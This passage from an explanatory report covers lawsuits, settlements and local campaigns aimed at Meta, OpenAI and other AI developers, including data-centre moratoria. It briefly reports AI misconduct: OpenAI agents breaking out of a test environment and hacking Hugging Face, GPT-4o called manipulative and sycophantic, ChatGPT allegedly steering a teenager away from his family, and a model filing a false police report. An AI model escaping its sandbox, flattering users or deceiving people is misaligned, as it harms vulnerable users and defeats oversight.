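| Average per year | $8.2 billion | $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion |
| Share of yearly American revenue | Very roughly a quarter | About 1.5% to 2% |
| What changes the payment | Number of cigarettes sold | Whether rivals accept similar terms |
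| Company documents | Public, on the internet | Seen by an auditor who reports in confidence |
| Main restrictions | Marketing | The product |

The revenue shares are estimates. The companies that signed in 1998 were selling very roughly 35 billion dollars of cigarettes a year in the United States. Meta's worldwide revenue was about 201 billion dollars in 2025, including roughly 80 billion from the United States and Canada. The guaranteed payments come to only about 0.6 percent of worldwide revenue a year.

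The tobacco payments acted like a tax on each pack, whereas the amount Meta owes does not rise with the time people spend scrolling. The settlement can therefore reduce teenagers' use only through its product changes, which depend on Meta identifying teenagers correctly. The company has a year to build a system that distinguishes between children under 13, teenagers and adults.

The settlement is the largest that states have won from a single company under consumer protection law, apart from those with the tobacco industry, according to the Wisconsin Department of Justice (2026). Several newspapers called it social media's "Big Tobacco" moment. It goes further than the tobacco agreement in one respect, since that agreement did not require changes to the cigarette itself. James Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, called the settlement proof that "the prospect of paying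 real money works".

Critics of the comparison point first to what the deal leaves out. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told Bansal and Hendrix that it does not address infinite scroll. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law, a group that sues technology companies, objected that it relies on parents to police features that the company could have designed differently. Thousands of suits by individuals and school districts continue, and the law professor James Grimmelmann predicted that the settlement would not slow them.

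On the evidence so far, the tobacco comparison holds for legal method, since states again pooled their cases, used discovery to obtain internal research, and settled once witnesses had begun to testify. It does not hold for the money or for disclosure. It will take years to find out whether it holds for health, because researchers still disagree about how much social media contributes to teenagers' depression, and a settlement does not resolve that disagreement.

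#### The free speech objection

Keller's main objection is that if a legislature passed these rules, American courts would strike down many of them under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A settlement avoids that obstacle because the company agrees to the rules. Cigarette makers gave up billboards in the same way, but the billboards were their own advertising. Meta has agreed to limit what its teenage users can read and say after midnight, although those users had no part in the negotiations.

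Gonzalez Rogers had also ruled that Section 230 barred families from demanding certain measures in court, including the default limits and the night-time lock. The threat of a large verdict thus led to changes that a court might not have been able to order. People who think the limits protect children will see this as the settlement's main success, while Keller sees it as a government getting around the constitution. Keller's objection has less force against the time limits than against some other possible rules, because the limits apply to every post alike and parents can turn them off.

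### Families against chatbot makers

AI developers have a weaker defence under Section 230 than social media companies do. The law covers information that somebody else provided, but a chatbot composes its own replies. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that the law would not protect such output. The developers can still argue that a chatbot's words are protected speech, or that software is a service, so the strict rules for defective products do not apply.

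Megan Garcia's case was the first important test. Her son Sewell Setzer, who was 14, killed himself in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. She sued the company, its founders and Google, which had licensed the company's technology and hired the founders. Her claims included negligence, wrongful death and selling a defective product without adequate warnings, and she asked for damages and changes to the service. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech.

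In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in several other states, on undisclosed terms. As a result, no appeals court ruled on whether a chatbot's words are speech. Character.AI had by then stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters. This was a substantial product change, but the lawsuits were only partly responsible, because regulators and legislators were also pressing the company. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026 too. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls this the first state action against an AI chatbot.

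Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam killed himself that April. They allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide with him at length and discouraged him from confiding in his family. Their legal claims resemble Garcia's. They asked for damages and for a court order requiring age checks, parental controls and a rule that ChatGPT end conversations about self-harm. OpenAI introduced parental controls a month later. In its formal reply, the company said that Adam had been at risk for years, that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken its terms of use.

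Seven more suits followed in California that November, on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. Their central allegation is that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was manipulative and "dangerously sycophantic", meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily (Fortune, 2025). Tech Justice Law and other lawyers filed four more suits on 14 October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that California's courts have combined many of the group's earlier cases into one coordinated proceeding, which the group expects the new suits to join. Such proceedings often lead to bellwether trials like the one in Los Angeles.

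All these cases have an identifiable victim, and some of the victims never used the product. The family of a man who died in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University has sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. Families of people shot in a Canadian attack allege that OpenAI knew of the attacker's plans eight months beforehand and did not warn the police, the Miami Herald reports.

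Statistics showed beyond reasonable doubt that smoking causes lung cancer, but a smoker could not easily prove that it had caused his own. Plaintiffs suing over chatbots have roughly the opposite problem. A transcript shows exactly what the chatbot told a user, but there is no comparable body of research on whether chatbots make suicide more common. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. Many of them would have been in danger anyway, and ChatGPT may have helped some of them. For decades, tobacco companies successfully argued that smokers had read the warning and made their own choice. OpenAI's arguments about prior risk and broken terms of use are similar, though less persuasive when the user was 16.

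The internal warnings about GPT-4o are relevant to the test of hidden knowledge. If discovery confirms them, a jury can conclude that OpenAI knew of a specific danger and released the product anyway. Timing is more of a problem, because OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. A verdict can't change that version of the product, although a family can still collect damages for any harm it caused.

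### State suits against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. The Florida Attorney General alleges that they misrepresented ChatGPT as safe while it aided mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people towards suicide and addicted minors. The suit rests mainly on the state's law against deceptive trade practices. The state also claims negligence and public nuisance, an old doctrine that lets a government act against interference with public health or safety. It wants the court to declare ChatGPT's sale in Florida a nuisance and to restrict how OpenAI collects children's data, according to EPIC.

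Florida's complaint quotes a 2017 note about whether OpenAI, then a nonprofit, should "just flip to a for-profit", according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. The note became public through Elon Musk's suit against the company. Tobacco companies used confidentiality orders to keep one plaintiff's documents from reaching the next, but OpenAI has not managed to do that with this note.

On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits that share long passages. They accuse OpenAI of claiming without good grounds that ChatGPT was safe, of designing it to flatter users and build dependence, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. They want changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties and damages. In a deception case they mainly have to show that OpenAI's statements misled consumers. Like the states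 that sued tobacco companies, they do not have to show what made any one person ill.

The suits also cover AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Iowa's suit has a separate count on how OpenAI tests such agents. In its complaint, Idaho refers to "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse", according to the Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Some states ask for limits on developing self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models share human values, Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports.

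OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children and would work with the states on industry-wide rules. It had launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, and the Associated Press notes that all the incidents in the suits may predate that version. In October, Common Sense Media reported that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

Eight attorneys general have sued OpenAI, far fewer than the 42 who sued Meta in 2023 (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). But Mississippi sued the tobacco companies alone in 1994, and the other states joined slowly. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, although a Republican president has encouraged AI companies to police themselves. More states may follow. Several had already sent OpenAI a subpoena about users' safety by June, according to Fortune (2026). In August a group of state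 attorneys general (2026) told the company to preserve everything it had on the Hugging Face intrusion. In mid-October the claims were at an early stage, and nine state courts were due to consider many of the same questions in parallel.

### Harm that has not happened yet

A person who sues for negligence must normally show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, breached it, and caused her injury as a result. The parents of a teenager who died can at least try to prove each of these, but nobody can yet prove them for a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

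The threat of a later lawsuit is also a weak deterrent against very large harms. In 1947 the judge Learned Hand described carelessness with a formula that law schools still teach. A company is negligent if

cost of a precaution < probability of the harm × size of the harm

Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and removes a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that would do $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, so a careful company would pay for the measure. But a company worth $500 billion can't lose more than that in court. Its shareholders' expected loss is therefore at most $500 million, so skipping the measure saves them money. Insurance could change this if insurers required the measure before providing coverage. But Anthropic has told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

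#### Asking a court to stop development

Courts can act before an injury occurs by issuing an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something, if the threatened harm is likely and money could not repair it. In 1966 a judge on Long Island granted such a request and temporarily stopped one county agency from spraying DDT.

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits, among them the consumer group Public Citizen, asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new AI models, according to Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with the July break-in and lists later incidents, such as a model that sent the Philadelphia police a false report. It argues that the companies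 have no reliable way to control their systems, and much of its evidence comes from their own leaders. For example, it cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent.

California's Unfair Competition Law suits this purpose better than negligence does. It forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice and lets a court ban the practice without awarding damages. The plaintiffs name five practices they consider unlawful, including self-improvement by AI systems and the development of artificial general intelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). A private plaintiff must have lost money or property, but the state's supreme court held in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement if it had to spend staff time countering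 the practice. As of the day after the filing, no defendant had responded and no judge had ruled.

The states say that OpenAI reassured people about a dangerous product, while the nonprofits cite developers' public warnings that their products are dangerous, rather than knowledge the developers hid. Both claims can be true, since a company may sell a chatbot as safe for homework and also warn about its successors. The warnings help show that the companies foresaw the danger, but the companies can say that they were describing AI in general, not admitting to a defect in a particular model.

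A complete halt looks unlikely. California's courts can decline to settle complex questions of economic policy, which they prefer to leave to legislators. A judge may also ask what an order against five developers would achieve if others carried on, much as the Dutch appeals court did when it overturned the order against Shell. That objection is weaker because the suit names five of the leading American developers, but a Californian court has no power over a laboratory in China. The suit could still matter if it survives the first motions and reaches discovery, because the plaintiffs could then ask for the results of the companies' internal tests.

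#### Changing the rules on liability

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), proposes making companies pay for catastrophic risks while there is still someone to pay. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that could have been far worse, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk the company took:

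extra damages = expected harm from the catastrophe ÷ chance of a smaller case that reaches court

If the expected harm is 10 billion dollars and the chance of such a case is 1 in 10, the extra damages would be 100 billion dollars. A company that expected to pay that much would have reason to spend 1 billion dollars on the precaution. The Hugging Face break-in is the kind of event Weil has in mind.

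Courts would face two obstacles in applying Weil's formula. First, a jury would have to estimate the probability of a disaster, on which experts disagree enormously. Second, the Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation for the actual injury. If the break-in did 10 million dollars of damage, punitive damages would usually be limited to less than 100 million, a small fraction of what the formula requires. State legislatures could tell courts to weigh the wider risk, but they could not remove this limit, because it comes from the Constitution.

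Legislators can also spare plaintiffs from proving the size of their loss. Copyright law already does this by setting a minimum payment for each work copied. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion for downloading pirated books, about $3,000 for each of some 500,000 titles, and the plaintiffs did not have to prove any lost sales. The judge had ruled that training an AI model on lawfully bought books was legal, so the company could continue building models.

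A law that set a penalty for each unsafe release would work in a similar way, but somebody would first have to define "unsafe". In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. It would also have let the attorney general sue a developer whose violation posed an imminent threat to public safety, before anyone was hurt.

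## Local opposition to data centres

A county commission can reject a data centre just because it doesn't want the building, whereas a court has to find a legal fault in an AI product before restricting it. American local governments had passed more than 300 moratoria on data centres by the end of October 2026, according to *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026), but the industry built faster than ever over the same period.

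### How a data centre gets built

Developers usually work on several of these steps at once, and the details vary by state.

| Step | Who decides | What residents can do |
|---|---|---|
| Land: the developer buys a site or an option to buy it | The landowner | Very little, since they rarely know about it |
| Zoning: farmland becomes industrial land | A planning board advises, then an elected council or county commission votes | Speak at hearings, demand conditions, vote members out, in some places force a referendum |
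| Electricity: the utility plans new lines and substations | The utility, the grid operator and the state utility commission | Oppose the contract, the rates or the route of a power line |
| Water and air: the site needs cooling water and permits for its generators | The water utility and the state environmental agency | Comment on permits, ask for a hearing, appeal |
| Tax relief | The state for sales tax, the county or city for property tax | Lobby against the exemption |

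Residents have the most influence over zoning because local officials decide it. But residents may learn of a project late, since developers often buy land through shell companies and ask local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements. Residents now object to this secrecy as well as to the projects.

Developing a data centre can take more than four years, according to Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (2026). Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells construction data to technology companies and investors. SemiAnalysis treats a project as fairly safe once the developer has at least two of land, a source of power, and permits. Opponents therefore have the most success early on, when many projects would have failed anyway.

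### Project Jupiter

Opponents of Project Jupiter, a huge data-centre campus planned for Oracle in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, lost the main local vote but helped to delay the project. On 19 September 2025 the county commission voted 4–1 to support it with up to $165 billion of industrial revenue bonds, which in New Mexico work mainly as a property tax exemption. In return, the developers offered the county $360 million over 30 years. They planned to start building within months and to open the campus by the end of 2026.

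They also planned to generate their own electricity in two gas-fired plants. This kept them out of the queue for a grid connection, but it meant they needed air permits from the state. A plant that can emit 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year counts as a major source and faces a stricter review. In November 2025 the company behind the plants applied for two separate permits, with limits of 248.90 and 249.97 tons. The state's Environment Department answered in December that the plants could actually emit up to 521 and 388 tons. The next spring, state and federal agencies raised one obstacle after another:

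- 20 March 2026: the State Land Office refuses to let the project's gas pipeline cross state land.
- 23 March: the Environment Department postpones its decision on the permits from April to July and orders a public hearing. It cites about 7,155 public comments and the company's plan to change its applications.
- 13 April: staff at the federal pipeline regulator object that the pipeline lacks clearance from the state's historic preservation office. Environmental groups join the case.
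- 27 April: Oracle withdraws the applications for gas turbines and applies to use fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons a year.
- 15 May: the federal regulator opens a full review of the pipeline, because the clearance has not arrived by the deadline.

The fuel cells would solve the air pollution problem, but they need the same gas. Knuhtsen and colleagues moved their forecast for the campus's first power from 2027 to 2029, although in June Oracle was still telling investors to expect delivery in the first half of 2027. Davis and Olson report that by September Oracle was taking steps to protect itself from the cost of delays. The opponents submitted comments and legal objections, but the company's attempt to stay just under the pollution threshold and its dependence on an unapproved pipeline probably mattered at least as much.

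A town that rejects a data centre may still end up with one. In September 2025 the board of Saline Township, Michigan, voted 4–1 against rezoning farmland for a data centre backed by OpenAI and Oracle. The developer sued within days, relying on a Michigan law that stops a township from excluding a legitimate land use altogether. *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) describes how the township of 3,000 people settled and let the project proceed. The township obtained about $14 million for purposes such as fire services and farmland preservation, less than 0.1 percent of the project's value, which Fortune puts at $16 billion. Other developers have begun suing to overturn refusals, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed*.

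Opponents stopped Project Jarvis, a proposal in Florida that would have used up to a gigawatt of electricity, enough for a medium-sized city. The developers offered to build their own water system and to set the buildings back out of drivers' sight. They lost a planning board vote in October 2025 and withdrew the proposal in February 2026, after the state's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, proposed regulating AI. Heatmap News' *Local Opposition to Data Centers Explodes in 2026* (2026) lists it as the largest project cancelled amid opposition in the first quarter of 2026.

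### What the counts include

Three organisations compile most of the figures that newspapers quote. Data Center Watch is a research project of 10a Labs, an AI security company, and sells its full list of projects. Its *Q1 2026* gives the best-known figure, 75 projects worth about $130 billion. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports Data Center Watch's count for the second quarter. Heatmap Pro, the data business of Heatmap News, reviews press accounts, public records and company announcements.

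The third-quarter figure of $64 billion comes from Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct, which released it in November. Relae counted 16 projects stopped by community opposition, up from seven a year earlier (Johnson, 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*). Local governments refused seven of the 16, and zoning bans ended four. Developers withdrew the other five (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*).

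| Period | Compiler | What it counts | Projects | Announced value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 48 | $156 billion |
| January–March 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| January–March 2026 | Heatmap Pro | Cancelled | 20 | $41.7 billion |
| April–June 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| July–September 2026 | Relae | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |

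For the first quarter, Heatmap Pro counted 20 cancellations and Data Center Watch counted 75 blocked or delayed projects, so most of the 75 were probably delays. The totals fell from $130 billion to $68 billion to $64 billion, but only the first two include delayed projects, so the drop doesn't mean that opposition was fading.

The dollar values are even less reliable than the numbers of projects, because they come from developers' announcements. An announced value covers many years of spending, much of it on chips that nobody has ordered, and a developer asking for tax relief has a reason to make it large. The total can also depend heavily on how one project is counted. New Mexico's agencies set Project Jupiter back twice in March. Its $165 billion value is more than Data Center Watch's total for all 75 projects that quarter, so the total can't include it at full value.

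These sums look modest beside the industry's total spending. Companies worldwide spent more than $700 billion on data centres in 2025 and were on course to spend over $1 trillion in 2026, according to a Dell'Oro Group analysis reported by CIO Dive. Schneier and Sanders put spending by American companies in 2026 at about $750 billion. Electricity is a better measure for comparison, because dividing a project's lifetime cost by one year's spending gives a misleading percentage. The 20 projects on Heatmap Pro's list would have used at least 3.5 gigawatts, about 9 percent of the 38 gigawatts that SemiAnalysis expects American data centres to add in 2027.

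All these counts are based on the assumption that opposition caused the outcome. Some of the projects had no customer or financing, and a developer may find it less embarrassing to blame local opposition than to admit this. The counts may also omit projects that companies quietly dropped because they expected opposition.

### Moratoria, freezes and ballot measures

Local moratoria were rare until 2026. Davis and Olson cite a survey by Michael Bommarito that found 173 new ones in June 2026, compared with eight in June 2025. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that most are pauses that give officials time to write standards. Some towns and counties acted before anyone had proposed a data centre there. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes several, including Superior, Wisconsin, which imposed a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data centre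 in a neighbouring town across the Minnesota border. Independence County, Arkansas, which was short of water, also had no proposal when it banned new data centres until 2031.

Tobacco and gas companies escaped many local rules by persuading state legislatures to override them. In 2026 several states instead added their own restrictions on data centres.

In April Maine's legislature passed what would have been the first statewide ban on data centres, but the governor vetoed it. The ban would have had little effect, because developers had planned less than five megawatts of capacity there. In July New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered a one-year pause on environmental permits for large data centres, the first statewide moratorium. SemiAnalysis estimated that the order delayed nearly one gigawatt of capacity. New York's fracking ban also began as a pause. In October Oregon froze air and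 water-discharge permits for data centres until July 2027.

Texas matters much more to the industry. Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026), in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, expect it to provide almost 30 percent of the capacity that the United States adds in 2028, or nearly 19 gigawatts. On 3 August the governor, Greg Abbott, ordered an audit of projects waiting to connect to the state's grid. On 21 September the state's environmental agency stopped issuing permits, which held up developers who had planned to avoid the queue by generating their own power. Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen called a prolonged freeze the biggest single risk to their forecast.

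The grid operator planned to file its audit report on 10 December, but the report won't restart permits by itself. Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who defeated Abbott in November, campaigned for a moratorium until the legislature protects household bills, gives communities a say and ends tax incentives for data centres. The legislature's regular session runs from 12 January to 31 May 2027. If permits stay frozen until the session ends, the pause will have lasted about eight months.

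*Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists 41 local measures on November's ballot, 21 of them in Ohio. Towns such as Piqua and Urbana banned data centres outright, while Defiance and three others banned those using more than 25 megawatts. One Wisconsin community will now hold a public vote on any development costing over $450 million. Opponents won 40 of the 41 votes, losing only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. Not all 40 wins produced bans, since some of the Illinois measures were only advisory.

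The federal government could still override the states. Schneier and Sanders note that the Trump administration has signalled that it is willing to do this and to put data centres on federal land. Companies would have good reason to ask for federal intervention because, as Aton points out, it is hard to lobby hundreds of local governments that are all writing different rules.

### Ireland and Chile

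*Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* (Korolov, 2026) reports moratoria on data centres in many places around the world, not only in the United States.

In Ireland, the main limit on new data centres was the electricity grid. Data centres used 5 percent of the country's metered electricity in 2015 and 22 percent in 2024. From 2021 the grid operator largely stopped offering them new connections around Dublin because it feared shortages. Environmental groups had campaigned for a halt, but engineers' warnings about blackouts had more influence. Several developers turned to the gas network to generate their own electricity. In December 2025 the energy regulator allowed new connections again, on condition that a data centre provides generation or storage to match its demand and that new renewable projects eventually supply 80 percent of its annual use.

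Residents in Chile forced Google to change the design of a data centre. The company planned to build the $200 million centre in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, during a long drought, and its application showed that cooling could use 169 litres of water a second. Neighbours organised, and in 2024 an environmental court partly revoked the project's permit because the review had not considered how climate change would affect the aquifer. Google said it would reapply with air cooling, which uses far less water but usually more electricity.

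### Who the opponents are

American opponents come from both parties. Barkin and colleagues examined 20 nominees for governor in the states that matter most to construction in 2028. Nine wanted a pause and 11 wanted conditions, with a roughly even split by party. Fortune, citing Data Center Watch, reports that the number of active local groups rose from 396 to 833 in the first three months of 2026.

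Few local opponents of data centres are trying to slow AI down. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs, land use and local control among their concerns. A resident of Wake County, North Carolina, told local reporters that the utility's customers, not the developer, would pay for new infrastructure. Others object to the noise of cooling fans and generators, or to losing farmland to a building that will provide few permanent jobs. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution, which Black environmental organisers had been fighting for years before the November votes.

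This mixture makes the coalition large, because a conservative farmer and a climate campaigner can oppose the same data centre without agreeing about anything else. It also lets a company win over some opponents without changing its AI products.

### How much computing power is at stake

SemiAnalysis checked projects one at a time to estimate how much construction the moratoria delay. In September it found about 20 gigawatts planned in places with local restrictions but expected only 1.5 gigawatts to be late. By October the estimate had risen to 2.3 of 21 gigawatts, in three projects, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. The 2.3 gigawatts are about 6 percent of the capacity SemiAnalysis expects the United States to add in 2027.

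Most moratoria do not stop or delay planned data centres. Some cover places where nobody planned to build, while others exempt projects that already have approval or expire before a project needs its next permit. Barkin and colleagues report that about three-quarters of the capacity due in 2027 in the 20 leading states was already under construction by November.

The October estimate left out the Texas freeze, which could delay more capacity than all the local moratoria combined. It also gives little information about 2028. SemiAnalysis forecasts that 62.2 gigawatts will be added that year, mostly at sites where work has not begun. Before the election, the firm calculated that about 30 of those gigawatts were in states where at least one candidate for governor wanted a pause. The effect of opposition may therefore grow, though a pause delays a project without necessarily ending it.

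Not everyone trusts these forecasts. Sightline Climate, another research firm, estimated that up to half of the projects due in 2026 could be late. SemiAnalysis replied that Sightline had counted projects that were announced for publicity and were never going to open that year. It said satellite images showed that two companies alone had more capacity under construction than Sightline had found in the whole country. *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (Axios, 2026) reports that Sightline was tracking only nine outright cancellations in February. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) acknowledges that the investor Brad Gerstner guessed the world would add about 25 gigawatts in 2027, roughly half of SemiAnalysis's forecast. But these disputes are mainly about whether companies can get enough power and equipment, and residents did not cause those shortages.

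#### Moving, adapting and paying

Blocked data centre projects often reappear. Companies hold land in several places and tend to withdraw before a vote they expect to lose, so that other counties can't cite a refusal. They then move to a friendlier county, submit a smaller or different design, or choose land that needs fewer approvals. Elon Musk's xAI, for example, converted an existing warehouse for one of its early sites.

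When developers have proposed several times more data centres than anyone can build, opponents can defeat many proposals without reducing the total built. By April 2026 the Texas grid operator had received requests to connect more than 410 gigawatts of new demand, mostly from data centres, though the state's record peak demand is about 85 gigawatts. SemiAnalysis considers 311 gigawatts of data centre demand there to be "phantom" projects that are unlikely to be built.

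Some companies generate their own power with on-site gas turbines to avoid waiting for a grid connection, which takes seven to ten years in several cities. But the turbines burn fuel near people who already opposed the data centre, and the pipeline and air permits can become new obstacles, as they did for Project Jupiter.

Other companies have accepted new costs or given up some secrecy. Meta agreed to cover the full cost of a power plant for one of its data centres. In Quincy, Washington, Microsoft spent $31 million on a plant that recycles water, then leased it to the city for $10 a year. Amazon Web Services and Google have started to give up non-disclosure agreements. These payments and moves towards disclosure are real constraints, and they may be all that many residents wanted. They are also cheap for companies that spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

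Local opposition affects AI more when powered buildings are scarcer than chips, because each delay then leaves chips idle. If chips are scarcer, a company that loses a site installs the same chips elsewhere and trains the same model. SemiAnalysis thought in October that the shortage could shift to chips, which would weaken opponents' influence over total computing just as their campaigns were growing. A developer short of computing could also limit what it sells to customers to protect its most important training runs, so a local ban might slow the use of AI before it slowed the next model.

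On this evidence, local opposition had changed where companies built data centres and what they paid by late 2026, but it had done little to reduce the computing power available to AI developers. A long freeze on new data centres in Texas is what would most likely change that.

### A distraction or a beginning

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, sympathise with residents who oppose data centres but think they should focus on something else. They argue that AI companies want to capture the value that whole industries, including law, medicine and teaching, now create. Blocking a data centre does not limit how the companies use AI in those fields. The companies can do without many of the data centres they propose, and Schneier and Sanders suspect they would rather argue about construction than about their products. Demand for giant data centres may also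 fall if smaller models come to run well on phones and laptops. Schneier and Sanders recommend state regulation of AI, a tax on AI computing, publicly controlled AI systems and limits on corporate money in politics.

They observe that opponents mostly defeat weak, early-stage projects, and SemiAnalysis's data agrees, though the two sources have little else in common. Their suspicion about what the companies want is harder to support. In New Mexico, Oracle would surely have preferred to have a pipeline on time than to have a useful distraction. They also wrote in July, before Texas froze its permits.

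The usual reply is that fights over sites train people and build organisations that can later take on larger targets. Yoder (2026), in *Climate activists take on a new foe*, reports that the climate movement has found new energy in local campaigns against data centres while national climate policy has stalled. Data Center Watch finds that statewide and national groups are joining disputes that began in neighbourhoods. The Environmental Defense Fund and the organisation that Lois Gibbs founded after Love Canal are encouraging precedents, since both grew out of local disputes.

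Those examples are famous because the organisations lasted. Many neighbourhood groups dissolve when the developer leaves, and a group that formed over electricity bills may lose members when the company agrees to pay those bills. Schneier and Sanders themselves call opposition to data centres a starting point, so the disagreement is mostly about whether people will go beyond that. Most of the 833 groups are less than two years old, so it is too early to tell.

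## Reporting, whistleblowers and public campaigns aimed at AI developers

Most opponents of data centres object to the buildings, but other people want to change what AI developers do, and many of them use methods from older campaigns. One method was to show that a company knew about dangers it denied, as the leaked tobacco papers did in 1994. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own share prospectus warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which makes this method harder to use against the company.

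### Do the warnings serve the companies?

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin nonprofit that investigates automated decision-making, published *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026). The article argues that AI companies make present harms look small by talking about a future catastrophe, whereas tobacco companies answered bad news by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril writes that before 2023, officials who discussed AI risks meant problems such as discrimination. In March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause in training new language models, but none of them paused. By September the president of the European Commission was repeating an extinction warning signed by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, and praising voluntary rules that the industry had designed. Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives planned this together, and thinks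 they noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it.

The events Kayser-Bril describes don't show that the warnings weakened regulation. The AI Act that the European Union adopted in 2024 put extra duties on developers of the most capable general models, which the Commission's 2021 draft had not mentioned. He says the Commission's president pushed to weaken the act a few months after her speech, but the Commission did not formally propose delaying parts of it until November 2025. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about catastrophe did not make readers worry less about present harms.

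Private papers also give his argument little support. Emails released through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI show its founders discussing the dangers of very powerful AI among themselves in 2015 and 2017, years before they had a chatbot to sell. Their concern seems to have been sincere, though it may have been mistaken.

Kayser-Bril's claim that the companies have not acted on their warnings is better supported. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment never to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Its chief science officer said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone". That June the company called for a pause, but only if several leading developers in several countries stopped on the same terms (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*). David Sacks, an adviser to President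 Trump, has accused Anthropic of using safety to burden its rivals, which the company denies.

A developer's public warnings are useful to its opponents, whatever its motive for making them. The nonprofits that sued five developers in November 2026 could quote Anthropic's chief executive without waiting for discovery, and a legislator can quote him at a hearing. Anthropic apparently sees the risk. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company told investors its views on safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action". But warnings also protect a company. New York tried to prove that Exxon had misled its investors, which is harder to prove against a company that has told them about the worst case.

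Reporters can still uncover details that a general warning leaves out, such as what a particular test found, whether managers released the model anyway, and what the company forbids its staff to say.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and never to mention the promise. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused, although he said the shares made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's shares and that he had not known about the clause allowing it to. Days later Vox published company documents containing such terms and his signature. Within a week of the first story, OpenAI told former employees that it would not take their shares,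 and released most of them from the promise.

Like the tobacco leaks, this exposure worked because a document undercut what an executive had said in public. It worked much faster, probably because OpenAI was competing for researchers who would read the story before accepting a job. It didn't change any product, but former employees could now speak. In June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called on AI developers to let staff raise concerns in public without punishment.

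### OpenAI's restructuring

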